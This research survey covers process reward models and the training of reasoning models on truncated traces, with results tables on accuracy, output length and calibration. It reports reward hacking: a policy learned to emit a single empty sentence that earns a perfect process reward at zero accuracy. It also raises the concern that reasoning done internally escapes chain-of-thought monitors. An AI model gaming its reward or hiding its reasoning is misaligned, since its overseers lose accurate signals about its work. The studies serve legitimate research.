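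Unfortunately, they are far from exact. The difference between two success rates near one half, each measured with eight completions, has a standard error of 0.25. In the invented geometry trace from the opening section, the largest rise between cuts was only 0.15. Bringing the standard error down to 0.05 would take 200 completions at each cut. Training a verifier on many noisy examples can average out much of this error, but the verifier will make errors of its own, and those can be systematic. (Some methods apply the same subtraction to forced answers, which require less compute.)

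### Why a success rate is not correctness

Suppose a solution contains the line 7 × 8 = 54. If the completer corrects the product to 56 and reaches the right answer, the wrong line gets a good label. The same thing happens if the answer doesn't depend on the product. But a correct but difficult opening may get a bad label because the completer makes mistakes later.

Researchers disagree about whether a step's label should measure its usefulness or its correctness. Setlur and colleagues argue that a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer, so a step reward should measure whether the step helps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. In their terms, a model trained on completions is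 closer to a value model, which predicts future success. I think the disagreement is mostly about purpose. A success rate is the right target for a forecast such as "I'm about 60% likely to solve this", but a poor target for telling a reader which line is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared process reward models trained on labels from different sources. They tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none. The F1 score below, out of 100, combines accuracy on solutions with and without mistakes. The last column gives accuracy when the model picks the best of eight solutions.

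| Source of step labels | Labeled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on its olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 7.7 | 64.3 |
| Completions, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Another language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

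Human labels worked best for finding mistakes, even though there were fewest of them. Completion labels did well on easy problems, and the Qwen team's gave the highest score on GSM8K, 74.0. On olympiad problems, the model trained on them classified only 41.3% of flawless solutions as correct, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on another model's judgments. One would expect this if completers often fail after correct steps on hard problems. The model trained on Math-Shepherd's data erred in the other direction, classifying 93.8% of flawless olympiad solutions as correct but locating the mistake in only 7.4% of flawed ones.

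The order is nearly reversed when the models choose among eight solutions, although the differences are small and a majority vote beat all four models with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. A process reward model that doesn't penalize the flaws will do well at this task, because only the answer counts. They also found that existing process reward models often gave the final answer step their lowest score. These models may have learned to grade the answer more than the steps leading to it.

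Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels from eight completions with human labels for the same steps in PRM800K. Across seven completers, the hard labels were 61–67% accurate, with F1 scores between 0.52 and 0.70. Larger completers did no better. A 32-billion-parameter completer had an F1 of 0.549, while a 1.5-billion-parameter one specialized in mathematics had an F1 of 0.698. A stronger completer makes fewer mistakes after a correct step but also recovers from more incorrect steps, so it can mislabel fewer correct steps but more incorrect ones.

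These figures are much worse than the 86% that Wang and colleagues measured. Their sample was small and came from grade-school problems, where solutions have fewer steps and a completer rarely fails by accident. The newer figures are probably more representative of the harder problems that reasoning models now work on.

### Repairing the labels

Several repairs use a language model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the labels from the completions and from the judge put its first mistake at the same step. This left about 40% of the solutions, but a process reward model trained on them found mistakes about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

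This filtering also changed which kind of label worked better. Luo and colleagues had found soft labels better than hard labels for classifying steps (70.1% accuracy against 63.3%). Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They think noise had hidden the difference. Another possible reason is that a correct step in a hard problem may have a soft label of only 0.3. Once the judge has removed most of the false positives, that low value reflects the problem's difficulty more than the step's correctness.

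Xie and colleagues instead have the judge read each successful completion. If the completion explicitly corrects the step being labeled, they count it as a failure for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy by 1 to 7 points, depending on the completer. They then train a process reward model on the cleaned labels and use it to rescore the training data. Where its score differs from a label by more than a set threshold, they replace the label with the score and start training again.

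The first change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3, and the second raised it to 57.4. GPT-4o scored 61.9 by judging the steps directly, and the Qwen team's released model, trained on a much larger filtered dataset, scored 73.5. The second change assumes that strong disagreement between the model and a label usually means the label is bad. If the labels share a consistent bias, the model will learn it, so it won't disagree with the bad labels. The judge also looks for explicit corrections, so it can miss a completion that uses the right value without mentioning the wrong one.

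Other work tries to use completions more efficiently. Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, start with 6 completions per step and sample up to 32 where the estimate remains uncertain. They report 76.2% accuracy on MATH500 when their process reward model guides a 9-billion-parameter model. That figure is hard to interpret because they also say that some of their training problems came from MATH500. *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce the noise in completion labels and the computation needed to produce them. Better sampling brings a label closer to the true success rate, but even the true success rate doesn't establish whether a step is correct.

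Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, train a model with two outputs. One estimates whether the steps so far are correct and is trained on another model's judgments. The other estimates the chance of future success and is trained on completions. They rank solutions by a weighted sum of the two outputs. With solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy across three benchmarks was 66.3% using correctness alone, 66.3% using Math-Shepherd's method and 68.3% using both outputs. The gain is modest, but it suggests that the two kinds of label contain different information.

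In a separate test of error detection, the correctness model did better on early steps and the success model did better on later ones. This makes sense, since a completer has more room to recover from an early mistake.

It is also possible to skip completions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, measure how much a step raises the log-probability of the correct answer, then subtract the average rise for several wrong answers:

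r_i = [log p(A | q, s_i) − log p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers B of [log p(B | q, s_i) − log p(B | q)],

where q is the question, s_i the step and A the correct answer. Labeling took 84% less time than with eight completions and generated 98% fewer tokens. On PRMBench, a test of detecting flawed steps, a model trained on these labels scored 58.8, compared with 38.8 for completion success rates and 49.6 for process advantages.

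This score, like a forced answer, may undervalue a step that prepares for later work. Lee and colleagues found the scores noisy at the start of a solution. Using completions for the first step and their own method for the rest raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 and still saved 82% of the tokens.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also use no answer key. They insert a plus sign after each supposedly correct step and a minus sign after the supposed first mistake, then measure how much probability a language model assigns to these marks. They score several solutions together, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones, and train a process reward model to choose the placements with the highest joint score. The trained model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on ProcessBench, depending on the difficulty of the problems, while the same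 language model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when it judged each solution separately. These labels avoid the noise of sampled completions, but they depend entirely on the probabilities that the scoring model already assigns.

### Style, substance and training against the score

A process reward model might learn to reward text that merely sounds like good mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this by editing solutions and measuring how their scores, which range from 0 to 1, changed. Some edits changed only the wording, while others broke the match between question and solution or inserted a false assumption. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and the researchers inspected cases with large score changes by hand. They tested the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, which looks for the first mistake, and a Skywork model of the same size, which estimates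 the chance of success.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models work as fluency detectors, but this test only partly supports that conclusion. Changes of wording barely moved either model's score, and making a solution wordier lowered scores slightly. The stronger evidence is that some serious faults were not penalized. Skywork's small response to false assumptions may partly reflect what it predicts, since a solver can often ignore or recover from a stray assumption. The results for swapped questions are also unclear. The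 averages show a larger response from the Qwen model, but Tiwari and colleagues write in the text that Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8 and the Qwen model's hardly changed.

Training against the scores exposed a larger problem. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, which contains no mathematics and therefore no mistake for the reward model to find.

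To see how much of the Skywork gain came from style, they rephrased the trained model's solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472, so style accounts for about 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rephrasing even though almost all the solutions were wrong, so most of the undeserved reward came from something other than their wording.

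This was a harsh test because a model this small solves almost no AIME problems, so an outcome reward would also have had little to reinforce. The experiment shows that scores can rise without accuracy improving, but not what happens when the model is capable of improving.

Gadetsky and colleagues provide that comparison. They trained three Qwen models on the harder MATH problems, with rewards from either their unsupervised process reward model or one trained on PRM800K's human labels. For a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, average accuracy across three benchmarks was about 43% with an ordinary outcome reward. It reached about 46% with the human-labeled reward model, before the model being trained began exploiting the scores, and 47% with the unsupervised one. So process rewards can improve accuracy for a while, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

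The human-labeled version eventually failed on all three models. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The unsupervised version completed training on both mathematics models without signs of exploitation, but it failed on the general-purpose model. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why the unsupervised version lasted longer.

Cleaner labels don't seem to be enough, since the Qwen reward model in the AIME experiment learned from filtered labels and this one learned from human annotators. A process reward model's accuracy on existing solutions may be a poor predictor of how accurately it scores the unusual text that a model writes after hundreds of updates toward higher scores. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates process reward models as easier to exploit than outcome rewards, especially through long but empty steps.

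Even without such training, the scores can be poor forecasts. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) finds that they estimate the chance of success poorly and become less reliable deeper into a solution. Searching step by step with these scores took more compute than picking the best of several finished solutions and was no more accurate.

One common precaution is to mix in outcome rewards, which a model can't earn with empty text. Gadetsky and colleagues tried this for 10% of the training problems, following earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who consider exploitation inevitable when process rewards are the only signal. With the human-labeled reward model, each of the three models still ended up exploiting it in at least one training run.

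## Training models to answer correctly from a cut trace

Besides training a process reward model to score traces, forced answers can train the reasoning model itself to answer well from whatever part of the trace it has. Such a model needs less compute to run and can answer by a deadline. The other effects of the training depend on which tokens receive the signal. A loss on the answer alone teaches the model to use unfinished reasoning, while a loss on the trace also changes the reasoning it writes.

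### Copying a better-informed copy

In the truncated-reasoning self-distillation of Silvestri and Cetin, the frozen copy of the model, or teacher, writes a full trace r of up to 8,192 tokens and an answer y for each question x. The trainable copy, or student, sees only a cut trace r̄, which keeps a random fraction of r, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Training minimizes

L = KL( p_teacher(y | x, r) ‖ p_student(y | x, r̄) ).

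The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives the answer 42 a probability of 0.97 and the student gives it 0.30, the loss is about 1.04 (grouping all other answers together). If the student gives it 0.90, the loss is about 0.04. Only the answer tokens count toward the loss, so the student gets no direct signal about what to write in its reasoning. Nobody checks the teacher's answer against an answer key.

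At test time, the trained model writes its own trace, and the experimenters force an answer if it hasn't finished within a token budget. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B when trained separately on GSM8K's grade-school problems and on the much harder Dolci Math.

| Token budget | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | Dolci before (%) | Dolci after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3 | 63.5 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
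| 256 | 54.7 | 86.3 | 9.9 | 13.2 |
| 512 | 83.2 | 92.1 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 2,048 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 17.2 | 19.9 |
| 4,096 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 23.3 | 22.7 |
| 8,192 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 34.2 | 24.2 |

On GSM8K, accuracy at 128 tokens more than doubles, while accuracy with the full budget falls by about one point. Silvestri and Cetin picked the best of four checkpoints using the same problems they report results on, which inflates the results slightly but can't explain a 37-point gain.

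Shorter traces explain part of the gain. On problems the model got right, the average trace fell from 783 tokens to 247 after training. A budget of 128 tokens covers about half of the trained model's typical trace but only a sixth of the original model's. The trained model may also be better at answering from unfinished reasoning. Giving both models the same cut traces would separate the two effects.

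The traces got shorter, which is odd because the loss isn't applied to the reasoning tokens. Silvestri and Cetin suggest that this happens because the objective discourages the model from relying on late reasoning, which may be missing. This explains why the model would need those tokens less, but not why it stops writing them. The same weights produce both the trace and the answer, so training the model to answer after unfinished reasoning may also make it more likely to stop reasoning sooner.

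On Dolci, that readiness kept the trained model from benefiting much from a larger budget. Doubling the budget from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens gained the original model 10.9 points and the trained model only 1.4. The trained model's correct traces had shrunk from 6,915 tokens to 3,328, so it mostly didn't use the extra tokens. The teacher may also have been poor. If it did as badly on the training questions as on the test questions, about two thirds of its answers were wrong, and the student learned to reach those wrong answers from less reasoning.

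Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of training questions. The model trained on GSM8K improved from 34.2% to 39.3% on Dolci at the full budget, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on the competition problems of MATH500. Training Phi-4-mini-reasoning on arithmetic puzzles raised its full-budget accuracy on MATH500 from 56.2% to 87.8%. This gain seems too large to come from learning to handle truncation, since the model's correct traces averaged under 2,000 tokens and rarely needed cutting. The training may have fixed something simpler, such as the format of the answers.

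### Paying less for later answers

Reinforcement learning with an answer key avoids copying a teacher's mistakes. Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, change how GRPO forms its groups. Where GRPO compares several separate traces, S-GRPO takes one trace and cuts it at eight random points. At each cut, the system inserts a sentence telling the model that time is limited and that it should start answering. The eight forced answers and the full output form the group. Going through them from the earliest cut to the end of the trace,

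reward = 1 / 2^(N − 1) if the answer is correct, otherwise 0,

where N is the number of correct answers so far, including this one. The first correct answer earns 1, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, and every token in that output receives it, reasoning and answer alike.

Here is an invented group with four cuts instead of eight:

| Reasoning tokens kept | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
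|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.35 |
| 2,000 | right | 1 | +0.65 |
| 3,000 | wrong | 0 | −0.35 |
| 4,000 | right | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| 5,000 (full trace) | right | 0.25 | −0.10 |

The full trace reaches the right answer but still gets a negative advantage, because the model could have answered sooner. The outputs overlap, so most reasoning tokens receive several of these signals, and the objective divides each output's signal by its length. Overall, training most strongly raises the probability of the tokens between 1,000 and 2,000, which first made a right answer available. It lowers the probability of the first 1,000 tokens, even though the later reasoning may have depended on them. This is a known weakness of forced answers, although averaging over many random cuts should reduce it.

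S-GRPO also provides a training signal when every answer is correct, which ordinary GRPO does not. With nine correct answers, the earliest gets an advantage of +0.78 and the answer from the full trace gets −0.22. However, the reward does not distinguish a lucky early guess from a well-supported answer.

Across five benchmarks, S-GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% and reduced its average output from 8,293 tokens to 4,922. Ordinary GRPO reached 82.3% with almost no change in length. The largest accuracy gain that Dai and colleagues report, from 70.0% to 76.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, is little evidence that training on cut traces improves accuracy, because ordinary GRPO reached 76.0%. There is much clearer evidence that it shortens output, which fell by 61% for that model.

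Cutting the traces did not shorten outputs on its own. When Dai and colleagues gave every correct answer a reward of 1, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 83.0% and its outputs stayed at about 8,200 tokens. When they rewarded only the earliest correct answer, outputs fell to 4,390 tokens, but average accuracy dropped to 81.7%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was 69.6% instead of 77.3%. The decaying reward is a compromise between these two schemes.

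Han and colleagues' method, Just-Enough Thinking, reduces the bonus more gradually as outputs get longer. The bonus for a correct output falls linearly with length, from the shortest correct output for that question to the longest, and never drops below a fixed minimum. They were motivated by a test on MATH500 in which a model kept about three quarters of its correct answers when given only the first half of each trace, and nearly half when given only the first quarter.

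Across five mathematics benchmarks, training with cut traces raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 58.9% to 63.3% and shortened its outputs from 4,765 tokens to 2,710. For a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.2% and length fell by a quarter. A standard reinforcement learning method without cut traces reached slightly higher accuracy on the larger model, 76.0%, but with longer outputs.

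In analyzing their training objective, Han and colleagues treat the sentence inserted at the cut, which claims that the model has enough information to answer, as part of the model's output. A correct answer therefore makes the model more likely to write that claim itself. This gives the model's self-assessment some connection to the truth, since wrong answers don't reinforce it. But the bonus for brevity can also encourage the model to claim it has enough information a little too soon.

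### Averaging over deadlines

Computer scientists have long studied anytime algorithms, which always have an answer ready and improve it if given more time. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, train reasoning models to behave like this. They maximize

J = E[ Σ_j P_j · r(x, z_≤b_j) ],

where z_≤b_j is the trace cut at budget b_j, r is the share of forced answers from it that are correct, and P_j is the probability that the deadline falls there. With evenly spaced budgets and equal probabilities, this is roughly the area under the forced-answer curve for correct answers.

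In training, the model writes eight traces per question and gives four short answers at each of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The text inserted to prompt an answer doesn't count toward the loss. Reasoning tokens and answer tokens get different training signals, although one model usually produces both. Each answer is scored only against the other answers from the same cut trace, which trains the model to answer as well as it can from the reasoning it has. A reasoning token gets credit for correct answers at later cutoffs, minus a baseline. Early in the trace, the baseline is mostly the accuracy of the other traces' later answers, and further on it is mostly the accuracy of this trace's earlier answers.

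Suppose that one trace yields only wrong answers at the first two deadlines and only right ones at the last two, while the group averages 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. With equal deadline probabilities and a discount of 0.5 on older scores, the formulas give these advantages:

| Reasoning tokens | Share correct at the end of the stretch | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,000 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0 | 0.28 |
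| 4,001–6,000 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 6,001–8,000 | 1 | 0.11 |

Preparatory reasoning keeps much of its credit here, unlike in the S-GRPO example. Text written after the answer is available gets the least credit, but that credit is still positive.

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and measured its accuracy at 32 token budgets on five mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over the budgets, accuracy was 39.8% before training, 43.0% with GRPO and 46.0% with equally weighted deadlines. At 8,000 tokens, GRPO reached 50.7% and the anytime version reached 52.5%, without the penalty seen on Dolci.

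Most of the improvement over GRPO did not require rewarding early progress. A version that rewarded reasoning only at the full 8,000 tokens, but kept the new baseline and the separate training of answers, averaged 44.9% over the budgets, which is almost two thirds of the improvement. It reached 52.7% at 8,000 tokens. Better extraction of answers from unfinished text can apparently raise a forced-answer curve quite a lot without any reward for reaching the answer sooner.

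Qi and colleagues also argue that improving performance at all deadlines should improve final performance, because the average accuracy over deadlines is a lower bound on final accuracy. This assumes that the model always extracts the best available answer, so that more reasoning never hurts. Han and colleagues found that cutting traces corrected some wrong answers, so real models break this assumption. The bound is also loose. With four equally likely deadlines, final accuracy could be anywhere from the average to four times the average.

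*Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that tells the model its budget in advance and adds a reward for the change in correctness between one cut and the next. The reward is positive when further reasoning corrects a wrong answer and negative when it makes a correct answer wrong. Like the progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues, these changes add up to a fixed total, so they help only if training credits each change to the tokens responsible for it. Rahman and colleagues report accuracy up to 8.3% higher than anytime training under tight budgets.

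### Reading a cut trace and writing one

Training on cut reasoning can also do harm. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter student model to complete tasks on websites by imitating Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher. Each training example contains a view of the page and the teacher's reasoning and action, which the student learns to reproduce. The reasoning blocks average about 1,000 characters. For some students, Lù and Reddy removed these blocks or kept only the beginning of each, leaving the action intact.

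| Reasoning in the training examples | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5 |
| None | 33.6 |
| First 500 characters of each block | 31.0 |
| First 250 characters of each block | 26.8 |
| (Student before any training) | 31.0 |

With half of each block missing, the student did no better than before training, and with three quarters missing it did worse. Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learned to write reasoning that breaks off mid-thought, and that this may be worse than acting without any reasoning. Complete reasoning clearly helps, but the evidence that cut reasoning is worse than none is weaker. The benchmark has 381 tasks, so the gap between 33.6% and 31.0% is only ten tasks and could easily be due to chance. The gap of 26 tasks for the shortest blocks is more convincing, though it is only about twice its standard error.

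This seems to contradict the mathematics results until one looks at the loss. For a page x, cut reasoning r̄ and action a, the web student minimizes three terms:

−log p(r̄ | x) − log p(stop | x, r̄) − log p(a | x, r̄).

The last term teaches the student to act well given unfinished reasoning, which is close to what self-distillation does. The first two teach it to write the start of its reasoning and then stop, so at test time the web student has to act on unfinished reasoning that it wrote itself. Silvestri and Cetin's student trains only on the answer, so it still writes an ordinary, complete trace unless someone interrupts it.

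| Training | Signal on reasoning tokens | Signal on answer or action tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | none | match the teacher's probabilities |
| S-GRPO | advantages of all the outputs that contain the token | advantage of that output |
| Anytime training | correct answers at later deadlines, minus a baseline | comparison with other answers from the same cut |
| Web agent with cut reasoning | imitate the cut text | imitate the action |

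S-GRPO also trains on cut reasoning, but the model wrote the reasoning itself, and a cut output gets a positive signal only if it leads to a right answer. The web student imitates every cut trace, including those cut just before the argument reaches its main point. Fixed limits always remove the end of a long block, where the teacher probably settles on its action, so the action may no longer follow from the remaining text.

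The experiments also differ in their tasks, models and sources of reasoning. A direct test would train two students on the same cut traces, one with a loss on the reasoning and one without.

### Early answers and early certainty

For self-assessment, the main worry about self-distillation is that it trains the student to match the confidence of a teacher that has the full trace. After finishing a calculation, the teacher may give its answer a probability of 0.99. The student may see only the first fifth of the trace, which may contain little more than a choice of method, but the loss still trains it toward 0.99. If it learns to be that certain that early, its confidence will exceed what the cut trace supports.

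But a student trained toward confident targets doesn't have to become confident itself. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) considers a student that can't see everything its teacher sees. With the KL loss in the direction used here, such a student does best by matching the average of the teacher's probabilities over everything the teacher might have seen. In the invented geometry trace from the opening section, 60% of completions from the first cut reached the right answer, while answers forced at that cut before training were right 10% of the time. If the teacher is nearly certain of whatever answer it reaches, the ideal student gives the right answer a probability of about 0.60 at that cut and splits the remaining 0.40 among the teacher's wrong answers. These probabilities are a calibrated forecast of the teacher's final answer, so on a question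 the teacher always gets wrong, the student would confidently predict the wrong answer.

Actual training is far from this ideal. The GSM8K model trained for 250 steps of 32 examples, or roughly one example per question. The student therefore rarely saw the same cut trace lead to two different answers, and had to generalize across questions to learn when to hedge. Hedging was rarely needed on GSM8K, because the teacher was right about 95% of the time. The student could learn to be certain early and then do the same on harder questions, where early certainty isn't usually safe.

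*The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) argues that a related kind of training, in which the teacher sees extra information such as a correct solution, makes the student overconfident. The student copies the teacher's confidence without having the information that justified it. The paper's proof of an optimism bias assumes that the extra information is helpful, for example because it comes from successful attempts. Self-distillation on cut traces doesn't select for success, so the proof doesn't transfer directly, although a dataset that the teacher nearly always gets right comes close to meeting the assumption.

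Reinforcement learning pushes the model toward certainty more directly. Suppose the evidence in a cut trace makes one answer 60% likely and another 40%. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model maximizes its average reward by always giving the first answer. The reward therefore pushes that answer's probability toward 1, whereas the KL loss would leave it at 0.60. The probability then shows which answer the model prefers, but no longer how likely that answer is to be right. This is a problem for early-exit systems such as DEER, which use these probabilities to measure confidence.

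Published evaluations of these methods concentrate on accuracy and length, and none seems to measure calibration before and after training. Other work gives some reason to check it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) finds that students inherit the confidence in their training labels. On one group of questions that the original model got right only 14% of the time, a student trained on that model's own stated confidence reported confidence of 0.756, while a student trained on an activation probe's readings reported 0.295. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that as a teacher is given more information, its student writes shorter responses and expresses less uncertainty. These changes accompanied better accuracy in science, tool use and coding, but worse performance in the paper's mathematics experiments.

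The missing test would be fairly easy to run. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) defines the overconfidence gap at a given reasoning budget as average confidence minus accuracy. The self-distilled model gets 63.5% of its 128-token GSM8K answers right, so if it gave them an average probability of 0.90, the gap would be about 0.27. Researchers could compute the gap at every cut before and after training, using the same cut traces both times and including questions unlike those in training.

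### Whether shorter traces are more honest

The best argument that these methods improve a trace is that they remove text written after the answer has settled. Silvestri and Cetin give an example about a boy who keeps 5 of his 25 lollipops and shares the rest among four friends. The original model calculates that each friend gets 5, checks the arithmetic, writes that it may have missed something, and divides again. The trained model does each calculation once and answers. Its trace is easier to follow and no longer presents a settled answer as uncertain.

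Length alone doesn't show that the same kind of text disappeared elsewhere. On GSM8K, training shortened the model's wrong traces from 2,546 tokens to 661, proportionally more than its correct ones. Some of the missing text may have been checks that would have caught an error.

Dai and colleagues describe S-GRPO as teaching a model to evaluate implicitly whether its reasoning is sufficient. But Qwen3-8B's outputs became 37% to 45% shorter on every benchmark, from grade-school problems to graduate-level science, which looks more like a general habit of brevity. The reductions for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model varied more, from 44% to 76%. Benchmark averages can't distinguish between these explanations for either model. A better test would compare attempts at the same question. A model that judges its own progress should stop sooner when an attempt goes well than when it contains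 a sign error, while a model with a general habit of brevity would stop at about the same length in both.

A model trained to answer correctly from a quarter of its old trace may also learn to do the missing steps internally, where a monitor reading the trace can't see them. Such a model would score as less faithful on the early-answering test of Lanham and colleagues. Other training methods do the opposite and penalize a model for being certain too early.

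## Rewarding progress and penalising early certainty

S-GRPO and anytime training reward a model for having a correct answer early. A reward can instead be based on changes in the forced-answer curve, so that a stretch of reasoning earns credit only if it raises the chance of a correct answer. This comes closer to measuring whether the reasoning contributes to the answer. Another method goes further and rewards a correct trace less if the model could already give the right answer near the start.

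### Meta reinforcement fine-tuning

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, first measured where long traces gain accuracy. They had a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 write traces for 40 olympiad-level problems, and split each trace into episodes wherever a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" interrupted the reasoning. After every five episodes, they cut the trace, told the model that it had spent enough time on the problem, and collected eight forced answers. Accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 episodes. In traces with 41 to 45 episodes, it often stayed flat or fell, and a majority vote over forced answers from an earlier cut was often more accurate than further reasoning. But traces that long probably come mostly from problems that are hard for the model, so some of the flatness may reflect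 difficulty more than wasted text.

Their training method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), treats forced answering as a second policy, μ. It has the same weights as the reasoning model but has to stop and answer at once. If J(μ | c) is the share of its answers that are correct given the question and the reasoning so far, c, then the progress made by an episode z is

progress(z; c) = J(μ | c, z) − J(μ | c).

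Training maximizes the outcome reward plus α times the progress of each episode, where α sets the weight of the bonus. An episode that raises the share of forced answers that are correct from 20% to 50% makes progress of 0.30. An episode that only rechecks a settled answer makes almost no progress, and one that leads the model to abandon a right answer makes negative progress.

Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards have the same form but use completions written by a separate prover. Forced answers take less compute than completions, but they give an episode no credit for preparing a later calculation.

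MRT is meant to reduce regret, a term from reinforcement learning. Here, regret is the gap between the model's forced-answer curve for correct answers and the best curve any model could achieve, summed over the episodes. Nobody knows the best curve, so Qu and colleagues reward progress instead.

The method has two versions. The first cuts each of the model's own traces at the highest point of the forced-answer curve, samples a correct answer from there, and trains the model to imitate the shortened result. The second uses reinforcement learning. It cuts a trace at a random episode boundary, then samples some outputs that continue reasoning and some that answer immediately. Since all the outputs start from the same text, comparing their rewards shows whether continuing was better than stopping.

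The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before training (%) | Outcome reward only (%) | MRT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | 47.1 |

These gains are two to three times those from outcome rewards, as Qu and colleagues say, but the two methods differ by only about one point. The token savings are more useful. MRT reached the same accuracy as outcome-reward training with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens, while an explicit length penalty cut DeepScaleR's average accuracy to 50.8%. The MRT models also had the lowest regret, but this is less informative because their training directly rewarded correct forced answers.

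### Rewards for single steps

In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*, Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut a trace at sentences containing words such as "so", "however" and "wait". They make the model answer several times at each cut, and reward the step between two cuts with the change in average accuracy. They call the reward verifiable because a rule checks the answers against the answer key, so they don't need a process reward model.

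Most steps don't change accuracy, so most rewards would be zero. A step with almost no effect therefore receives a share of the next noticeable change, if that change comes within a fixed number of steps. The share shrinks with distance. For example, suppose accuracy at four successive cuts is 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.0, and the share halves with each step back. The three steps then earn 0.225, 0.45 and 0.9.

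The results below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that accepts a separate reward at each position.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Output length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 9,127 |
| PPO with outcome reward | 46.0 | 7,675 |
| Stepwise reward without sharing | 45.5 | 5,820 |
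| Stepwise reward with sharing | 46.2 | 4,502 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but outputs became half as long. This happened without a penalty on length, perhaps because extra text can only lower the curve once forced answers are nearly always right. Yue and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 look for useless steps in 500 solutions to MATH problems. It found them in 312 solutions before training and in 126 afterwards.

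*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines progress differently, as how much each step raises the log-probability of the correct answer. It uses this measure to divide a length penalty among the steps, so the penalty depends on what a step contributes as well as on the length of the trace.

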